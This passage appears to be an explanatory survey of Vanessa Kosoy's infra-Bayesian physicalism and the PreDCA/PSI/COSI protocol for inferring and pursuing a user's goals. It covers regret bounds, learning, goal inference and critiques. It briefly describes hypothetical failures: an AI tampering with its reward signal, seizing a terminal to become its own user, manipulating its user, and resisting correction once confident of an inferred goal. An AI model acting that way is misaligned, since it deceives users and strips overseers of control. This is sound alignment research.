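Kosoy and Appel argued in 2021 that bridge rules slow learning. A regret bound could confirm that agents without bridge rules learn faster, and it could also support Kosoy and Appel's fair definition of consistency with a policy. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls regret bounds critical for proving that an agent is safe and aligned, and suggests that they could define what it means for an algorithm to be an agent. The emphasis on regret bounds comes from a wider research programme, surveyed in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), that applies learning theory to AI alignment.

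The 2021 paper does not prove a regret bound for physicalist agents. About a year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems and had worked mostly on bounds for simpler agents. The 2025 paper still calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap, and nobody appears to have published a bound for physicalist agents since.

### Cheap experiments and traps

The 2021 paper suggests a simple first theorem: if an experiment with very little loss reveals the true hypothesis, the agent should do almost as well as if it had known that hypothesis from the start. Suppose that under one hypothesis going left has a loss of 0 and going right a loss of 1, and under another the losses are swapped. If the hypotheses are equally probable, an agent that has to guess expects a loss of 0.5. If an experiment with a loss of 0.01 reveals which hypothesis is true, the agent's loss and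 its regret are both 0.01.

This is obvious for a Cartesian agent, but a physicalist agent depends on the fair definition to trust its memory and its computer, so a proof would test whether the definition justifies that trust. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges that formal guarantees need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.

Some experiments are irreversible. In an example from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the agent's first move sends it to Heaven, where its loss is 0 on every later step, or to Hell, where its loss is 1. Under the first hypothesis, going left leads to Heaven and going right leads to Hell. Under the second, the directions are swapped. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected regret per step is 1 − p under the first hypothesis and p under the second. At least one of these is 0.5 or more,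 however long the agent lives.

A move with irreversible consequences like this is called a trap. According to the essay, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps. A physicalist agent cannot ignore the problem, because its hypotheses include ways for it to be damaged or destroyed. Kosoy has concluded that it is impossible in general to learn which hypothesis about the physical universe is true.

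Even a calculation can be a trap for a physicalist agent. Suppose the agent wants to know a program's output, but its loss rises by 10 if the program runs. Running the program makes the output manifest, and the agent cannot undo this by deleting the result, because manifest facts belong to the whole history of the universe.

### Learning mathematics instead of physics

Kosoy later proposed that the agent should learn facts about computable mathematics, meaning the outputs of programs that eventually stop. In this proposal, the agent's beliefs about physics stay in a fixed prior. For each computational universe, this prior gives an imprecise belief about which facts would be manifest.

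In the Heaven and Hell example, the agent still cannot learn which way leads to Heaven. But if its prior gives a probability of 0.9 that Heaven is to the left, the best plan is to go left, with an expected loss of 0.1 per step. In realistic cases, finding the best plan according to the prior would take an enormous calculation. The agent learns the results of such calculations using three modules.

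- The Simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs experiments, such as rough simulations of what a plan would lead to.
- The Learner is the learning algorithm. It tells the Simulator which programs to start and stop, reads the results, and writes a program for the Controller.
- The Controller is another general-purpose computer, connected to the agent's sensors and motors. It runs the Learner's program, which serves as the agent's policy.

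During training, the Learner works with the Simulator and receives no observations from outside. During deployment, the Controller acts in the world. The agent can therefore enter a simulated Hell many times before it takes its first real action.

Kosoy's definition of learning compares the agent's loss after each amount of training time with the best policy's loss. Averaged over all training times up to N, the difference must be at most ε times the highest probability that the agent exists, where ε shrinks to zero as N grows. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent exists with probability at most 0.001. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the agent's choices can change the expected loss by at most 0.001, so a limit of ε alone would allow it to make the worst choice every time. Multiplying ε by the highest probability of existence lowers the limit to 0.00001.

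The Learner also needs to act at random. Suppose a plan has to work in a million simulated cases, and the Learner can check only 1,000. If it always checks the same ones, then under a worst-case hypothesis, the plan can succeed in those cases and fail in all the others. If it chooses cases at random and the plan fails in half of the million, the chance of seeing no failure is less than 1 in 2^1000.

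Random choices are a problem when the universe runs many copies of the agent, because even a very unlikely choice may then leave a trace somewhere. Kosoy therefore scores a random policy leniently, by taking the smallest value, over all policies, of that policy's loss plus its distance from the agent's own policy. Suppose the agent blunders with probability 0.000001, and Omega imposes a loss of 1 on any agent whose probability of blundering is above zero. A policy that never blunders has a loss of 0 and is only 0.000001 away, so the agent's score is at most 0.000001.

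The definition also leaves out the side effects of running programs on the Simulator, because counting them usually rules out the unlimited experimentation that learning requires. Kosoy defends both choices by arguing that an agent should answer for its decisions, not for how it reached them. This is reasonable when the only consequence is Omega's reaction to a tiny probability, but less convincing when the side effect is a suffering mind. Kosoy also considers the risk of something inside the Simulator attacking the agent's hardware, but thinks this unlikely during training, when nothing in the Simulator can observe the outside world.

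The proposal may reduce the conflict between updateless choice and learning that Demski described. Suppose Omega uses a digit of pi as its coin. The agent pays if Omega uses a new digit each time, but if Omega uses the same digit at every level of training, the agent eventually learns it and stops paying for the sake of the other outcome. Kosoy has not yet worked out exactly when the agent's behaviour approaches that of an ideal updateless agent.

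This is a definition of successful learning, and no published algorithm provably meets it. Kosoy assumes that the Simulator can run any program, and that any program that eventually stops does so quickly compared with a long enough training period. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studied agents that use the results of smaller computations to predict the results of those that require too much computation to run. When there is no limit on how long the answers take to arrive, even an optimal forecaster's average regret may never reach zero. Their algorithm's predictions eventually approach the best possible ones, but they could give only very weak bounds on how long this takes.

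### What ordinary infra-Bayesian agents can learn

Researchers have proved much more about Cartesian infra-Bayesian agents that face a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an option and sees an outcome. In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets a town's traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach on one road or to the cinema on another, and a third road crosses both. The total number of leisure trips and the traffic on the third road each have a fixed but unknown average. The split between the beach and the cinema can change for any reason, including the lights.

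If a light is red for r seconds and green for g, the average driver waits r²/(2(r + g)) seconds. With 30 seconds of each, the wait is 7.5 seconds. If the beach road gets 40 seconds of green and 20 of red, and the cinema road gets the reverse, drivers to the beach wait 3.3 seconds on average and drivers to the cinema wait 13.3. In the worst case, everyone goes to the cinema and waits 13.3 seconds on average instead of 7.5. The algorithm should therefore treat the two roads alike, and only has to learn how much traffic they carry together compared with the third road. Kosoy proves that the algorithm's regret after N days grows about as fast as √N.

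Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a very general class of repeated decisions. They asked how much an agent might lose under hypotheses that its next observations could hardly distinguish from its present beliefs. The answer determines whether any algorithm can keep regret over T rounds below T^c for some c less than 1. They also applied the theory to agents that act over T separate episodes of several steps each. Their regret bound grows about as fast as √T, while the previous best grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, these factors are 1,000 and 10,000. However, their algorithm can need too much computation to be practical.

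*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for a special case in which options and outcomes are points inside balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the option to the average outcome. A simple version of the algorithm works as follows.

1. Keep a region of average outcomes that seem possible for each option.
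2. Choose the option with the best worst case in its region. If some option's region is empty, choose that option instead.
3. Repeat the option n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

The fourth step happens only about log n times. In all the other blocks, the average outcome is no worse than the algorithm expected. If we ignore constants and logarithms, regret is at most n + T/√n. For T = 1,000,000 rounds and n = 10,000, that is 20,000. A refined version reduces the growth of regret to about √T. But Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any of them would also give fast algorithms for a huge range of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

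### From bandits to physicalist agents

In these results, the agent can calculate its loss from what it did and saw, but a physicalist agent's loss depends on programs running anywhere in the universe, most of which it never observes. Each round or episode in these results also starts afresh, so the effects of a mistake last only until the next one, whereas a physicalist agent has a single history with possible traps. With the 2025 transform, even learning a true hypothesis may not limit the agent's loss, because a more detailed hypothesis can add possibilities.

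A regret bound also describes what happens as time goes to infinity, but the 2021 theory has a fixed time horizon and finitely many programs. In 2023, Kosoy proposed handling infinitely many programs by restricting the functions s that the bridge transform tests. Each program's new output may depend on only finitely many old outputs, and each old output may affect only finitely many new ones.

Calculating the transform directly is infeasible even with finite sets. Ten programs with two outputs each give 1,024 computational universes, more than 10^308 possible sets of manifest facts, and more than 10^3,082 functions to test. An agent's own code adds far more programs, since each history counts as a separate program. With two actions, two observations and 20 steps, there are about 370 billion histories. Some hypotheses allow shortcuts, such as those that consist of total uncertainty about a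 list of pairs. Kosoy and Appel suggest studying how hard the general calculation is, but have not published an answer. The hardness results for bandits, which are much simpler, make a fast general method seem unlikely.

### The missing prior

Kosoy's learning proposal leaves all beliefs about physics to the prior, so it needs a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Kosoy has sketched one in which each hypothesis is a program that consults two oracles. One oracle answers questions about programs according to the correct computational universe y, and the other answers them according to an alternative y′. The program must decide whether y′ belongs to α, the set of manifest facts. It may answer "no" only if the oracles gave different answers to at least one of its questions.

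Suppose the hypothesis describes a universe with a working calculator. To determine what appears on the screen, the program queries both oracles for 7×9. If they return 63 and 56, the program may exclude y′, and this makes the product manifest. If the calculator is switched off, the program doesn't need to make the query, and without it the program cannot exclude a y′ that differs from y only in that product. It can never exclude y itself, because if y′ were y, the two oracles would agree on everything. The program can also read random bits, which represent probabilities, and "ambiguous" bits, which represent Knightian uncertainty.

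Nobody has shown that short programs of this kind link computation to physics in the right way. Kosoy's definition of learning would not reveal a bad prior, because it compares the agent only with the best plan according to that prior. An agent whose prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to the wrong door could meet the definition and still walk into Hell.

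## Using the theory to specify an aligned AI

Kosoy has proposed a use for physicalist agents, even though they still lack a learning theory and a prior. In 2022 Kosoy described PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), a protocol for an AI that works out what its user wants and then pursues it. At the time, Kosoy considered it the most promising approach to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals of the people it serves.

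In most approaches, people tell the AI what they want through rewards, ratings or instructions. The AI may then gain by tampering with these messages, like the agent that puts a photograph of smiling faces in front of its camera. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) explains that PreDCA has no channel for such messages. A physicalist hypothesis describes the whole universe, including the user, so the AI can infer the user's goal from what the user does.

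Under each hypothesis in its prior, the AI takes these steps.

1. It applies the bridge transform to find which programs run.
2. It picks out the programs that are agents.
3. It identifies its user among these agents.
4. It infers the user's loss function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the smallest expected loss across all hypotheses, evaluating each hypothesis with the loss of whoever is the user under it. These steps define what the AI should aim for but are not an algorithm. Kosoy hopes a practical algorithm can approximate them.

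### Recognising an agent and its goal

Any behaviour is perfect for some goal, because we can always say that the agent wanted to do exactly what it did. Kosoy excludes such contrived goals by subtracting the length of a goal's description from a measure of how well the program serves it. One version of the score is

S(L) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well on L] − K(L),

where L is a loss function and K(L) is the number of bits in its shortest description. The first term is the intelligence measure g. A program is an agent if some loss function gives it a high enough score, and the loss function with the highest score is its inferred goal.

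In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. She may want exactly those four items in that order, but "pick red things" is a simpler explanation. Now suppose Alice's program makes ten choices, each from eight items, one red and four round. It picks the red item every time, and five of its picks are also round. A random policy would pick ten red items with probability 8^(−10), or 2^(−30). Suppose also that "pick red things" and "pick round things" each take 12 bits to describe.

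| Possible goal | g | Length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick red things | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Pick these ten items in this order | 30 | At least 30 | At most 0 |
| Pick round things | 0.7 | 12 | −11.3 |

If the program picks a red item only nine times out of ten, g for "pick red things" falls to about 23.9 and the score to 11.9, but this is still the highest of the three scores. The AI would treat the other choice as a mistake and, when acting for Alice, would pick the red item all ten times.

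A real person's program also determines what they would do in situations they never encounter. But the universe runs it only on the inputs the person actually receives, and many programs give the same outputs for those inputs but different outputs for others. Kosoy suggests in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that we should probably choose between them by description length.

Behaviour reflects beliefs as well as goals. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain has a probability of 0.5 and count getting wet as a loss of 10, or think it has a probability of 0.25 and count getting wet as a loss of 20. The expected loss from getting wet is 5 in both cases. Kosoy therefore expects that an AI inferring beliefs and goals together could recover only the product of probability and value.

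A reader's comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a problem with versions of the score that draw random policies from a simplicity prior. A very capable agent can have very short code, such as "try every plan for an enormous number of steps and keep the best". Simple policies that do just as well are fairly probable under that prior, so the agent gets a low score. Kosoy agreed, and said that a realistic version must count a program's computing time as well as its length.

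### Finding the user

The AI will find many agents that it should not serve, including animals, strangers and other AIs. PreDCA narrows the candidates to precursors, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. An agent H is a precursor if, for some policy, assuming that H follows it implies that the AI's code does not run. (With the 2021 transform, this can only mean that the code need not run.) Soto's examples include the person who pressed the start button, their cat (which could have gnawed through the power cable) and distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago.

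An agent whose existence depends on what the AI does cannot be a precursor, so the AI cannot create a new agent that is easy to please and treat it as the user.

The definition breaks down if a hypothesis is certain that H creates the AI. For example, if an engineer is sure to build it, assuming that the engineer refuses leaves no weight in which to check whether the AI runs, so the definition can miss the most obvious precursor. Kosoy proposed also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis that are about as simple and leave the engineer's choice open. Kosoy still listed possible serious gaps in the definition among the main worries about PreDCA, and thought that only more mathematical work on how physicalist agents interact could settle the question.

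Kosoy later suggested applying the bridge transform twice as a more elegant way to find out which programs influence others. The first transform gives the manifest facts about the AI's code. We then treat these facts as the physical state and apply the transform again. If the AI's code runs only when the engineer's program outputs "build", the manifest facts about the AI depend on that output, so the second transform shows the engineer's influence.

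In the 2022 version, the AI then sorts its precursors into humans, irrelevant agents such as animals and earlier AIs, and malign agents such as the simulators in a simulation attack. It discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. It would tell the groups apart using their intelligence, their computing resources and a rough model of human brains, but Kosoy had no concrete plan for building this classifier.

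To find one particular user, the AI can measure who is closest to it in the chain of cause and effect. Suppose the AI prints one of eight symbols at random, which carries 3 bits of information. Someone at the screen receives all 3 bits within a second. A colleague who reads the log receives them a day later, and a stranger abroad receives none. The AI can also measure influence in the other direction, from a person's actions to its own camera. Only someone sitting in front of the AI both affects it and is affected by it this quickly.

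### Acting on the user's goal

The AI infers the loss only from the user as they were before the AI began to influence them. It therefore gains nothing by persuading or altering the user so that they want something easier.

If there are several users, or different users under different hypotheses, the AI has to combine their goals. Kosoy suggests Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of everyone's gains relative to a fallback plan. Suppose one plan gives two users gains of 9 and 1, and another gives each of them 4. The AI chooses the second plan because its product is 16 and the first plan's is 9, even though the first has the larger total.

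Kosoy uses the term "superimitation" for inferring an agent's goal and then pursuing it better than the agent does. The AI can probably infer a goal exactly only from a perfect agent, which it could not then outperform. With an imperfect agent, errors in the inferred goal may cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. Kosoy therefore proposes giving the AI an advantage that does not depend on the inference, preferably a faster computer. For example, an AI that has inferred that someone plays chess to win could use a faster computer to look many more moves ahead than they can. But a faster computer does not make the inferred goal more accurate, and it also lets the AI pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

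### From PreDCA to COSI

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy presented a revised version of the protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, or PSI, "previously known as PreDCA". An undated note added to the same text gives it a third name, Computational Superimitation, or COSI. The note does not describe a change in the method, so COSI seems to be just a new name for PSI.

The change from PreDCA to PSI was larger. The 2023 description has no classifier, no model of human brains and no explicit test for precursors. It relies on the fast loop between the AI and the user during the AI's early history. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. The room must therefore contain no other agent that could qualify as the user, or the AI might serve the wrong agent.

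Kosoy dropped the classifier because of the conjecture that physicalist agents in the same universe will come to agree. Simulators who want to deceive an AI that watches its user closely must also simulate the user, so a physicalist user would expect to be in the simulation too. This reasoning fails if a crude imitation of the user can fool the AI. Kosoy suggests that the AI might then have to accept crude imitations as possible users.

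The 2023 text also says that a proof of alignment should show the AI approximately minimises the user's expected loss, calculated with the user's own beliefs. The calculation uses the user's beliefs, even though the AI will know more, because a person deciding which AI to run has only their own beliefs to judge by. An AI that starts from the same beliefs and gathers more evidence can still make better decisions than the user.

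### Which steps need physicalism

Inferring a goal from behaviour does not require physicalism. The score works for a Cartesian agent with a known set of actions and observations, and Kosoy recommends studying superimitation in that setting first.

Physicalism becomes necessary when nobody has told the AI what counts as the user's inputs and outputs. A person's inputs could be the light on the retina or the signals that reach the cortex, and their outputs could be muscle movements or an inner monologue. An AI that learns from sensors attached to someone's muscles may learn about the sensors instead of the person. The bridge transform avoids this by giving the AI a list of running programs, from which the score can select the agents. It also lets the AI compare the influence of different programs without starting from its own viewpoint. Kosoy does not know where this method would place the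 boundary between an actual person and their surroundings.

The AI must also decide whether to model its user as a physicalist agent. If the user is one, the AI can adopt the inferred loss directly, and the conjecture about agreement may apply. If the user is a Cartesian agent, Kosoy suggests that the AI could either add a bridge rule for the user to its own hypotheses or translate the user's loss into a loss about programs. Under the 2025 revision, the translated loss need not obey the monotonicity principle. But neither option makes the user reason like a physicalist, so the argument that the AI and the user will share their beliefs would need another basis.

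### Do people have a loss function?

Many people object that humans are too inconsistent to have a loss function. Kosoy replies that when people learn about an irrational habit, they usually recognise it as irrational and change their behaviour if it matters enough. This suggests that the habit comes from limited information, limited thinking time or random error rather than from their values. If a person is better described as several agents, or as an agent whose preferences change over time, Kosoy thinks the theory may need an extension. But the parts might cooperate well enough to act as one agent.

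Kosoy also argues that anyone who asks whether an AI is aligned already assumes that people have more or less definite values. Kosoy compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison supports treating human values as an approximation, but astronomers know that a few stray particles hardly move the centre of mass. Nobody has established a similar limit on how far an inferred loss function could be from what a person cares about.

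Some results also suggest that the inference could leave much of the user's loss function undetermined. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI's policy is the best one for two different loss functions, then the two must agree closely about long-run outcomes. Kosoy withdrew the conjecture in that form after a reader's comment beneath *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. If the best policy never takes a certain action, we can assign the worst possible loss to everything that would follow that action, and the policy remains the best one. Similarly, the behaviour of someone who would never board a ship may not reveal which voyages they would prefer. This matters for alignment because a powerful AI could bring about situations that its user would never have chosen to enter. The preference for short descriptions will select some loss function for these cases, but not necessarily the right one.

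*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that humans do not match any mathematical object of manageable size, so every exact statement of how an AI should relate to a person is likely to be wrong somewhere. For example, if designers define the user as whoever has access to a certain terminal, the AI could seize the terminal and become its own user. PSI addresses this example because the AI looks for its user in its early history, before it could seize anything. The general objection is harder to answer, because the AI has to act on a particular loss function even if its infra-Bayesian hypothesis is vague about how a person's mind works.

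### Soto's objections

Soto later published a critique of PreDCA, and Kosoy replied. One objection is that the bridge transform detects which outputs the universe contains information about, rather than which programs it executes. Suppose program P searches for a structure that proves a mathematical theory consistent, and program Q simulates a person who receives an electric shock if a search for contradictions in the theory succeeds. Q outputs whether the person screams. If one of the two searches is certain to succeed within the time allowed, P's result determines Q's. Running P therefore makes Q's output manifest, although nobody has simulated a person.

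Kosoy answered that the universe would then contain only one bit about the supposed person. A real or simulated person produces many other outputs along the way, and the AI would find traces of those. This is a good reply as long as the AI looks for a series of a person's responses, not only one final output.

Soto also suspected that simulators could pass the user test by subtly changing the simulated world so that they responded to the AI even faster than the user did. Kosoy replied that the simulators still have to compute the user's responses to the AI, or the AI will notice that the simulation is false. The user therefore still responds fast enough to pass the test. If the simulators do too, the AI finds two users and discards the hypothesis. When Soto pointed out how many kinds of attack were possible, Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where a protocol can resist a vast range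 of attacks if its assumptions hold. But cryptographers have precise definitions and proofs for such protocols, and PSI is still an informal proposal.

Soto also worries that the AI would lock in humanity's present values, including quirks that later generations might have outgrown. Kosoy does not consider this a serious problem, because people's present values can include a wish for moral views to keep developing. The AI would have to infer that wish correctly. Kosoy acknowledges that once the AI is confident about who its user is and what they want, it will defer to the user only as far as the inferred loss requires. If the inference is wrong, the user may not be able to correct it.

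A reader asked whether harmful agents could also arise in the procedure the AI uses to update its hypotheses. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that researchers had proved, or at least had good reason to believe, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. The protocol's safety therefore depends on a learning theory for physicalist agents, which does not yet exist.

### When would it be safe to build?

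Kosoy argues in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that a full superintelligence may be easier to align, using PSI or something similar, than an AI confined to one narrow task, which is where many safety researchers would rather begin. Soto explains the reasoning with a well-known test problem, in which an AI must make an exact copy of a strawberry, cell by cell, and then do nothing else. The AI couldn't infer this goal from any human, because no human has it, but it could infer the goal of making the world go well from people who want that.

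An AI of this kind would have enormous power, and Kosoy has sketched promises that its builders should make. The most important is that nobody should predictably regret supporting the project or failing to oppose it. The AI would also obey international law, except where breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. These promises matter only if the AI is aligned. As evidence that it is, Kosoy would want a detailed mathematical theory whose assumptions researchers had checked using computational experiments and knowledge from other sciences.

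In 2026 the critic who objected to exact definitions of the user also asked who would decide that the evidence was good enough. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* describes COSI as resting on assumptions that very few people understand well enough to question. The critic hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had specified alignment correctly and then try to build a superintelligence.

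Kosoy replied that CORAL, Kosoy's research group, does hope to build one based on COSI or a successor, but only when four conditions hold.

1. The theory is much more developed than it is now.
2. Researchers have reduced its assumptions to a simple core, studied what follows from them, and connected them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.
3. Researchers have tested the assumptions on small models, using tools from the theory to examine how the models work inside.
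4. There is no time for stronger tests, because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to agree to a pause.

Kosoy invited criticism from other researchers and promised to support a worldwide moratorium that would also bind CORAL. Without a moratorium, the group will not commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which Kosoy expects never to come. Kosoy's position partly addresses the critic's concern, since the threat from other projects would not be enough reason to build the AI if the theory was still immature. But the conditions do not specify how much development or testing is enough, and without a moratorium or a consensus, the people who want to build the AI would decide.
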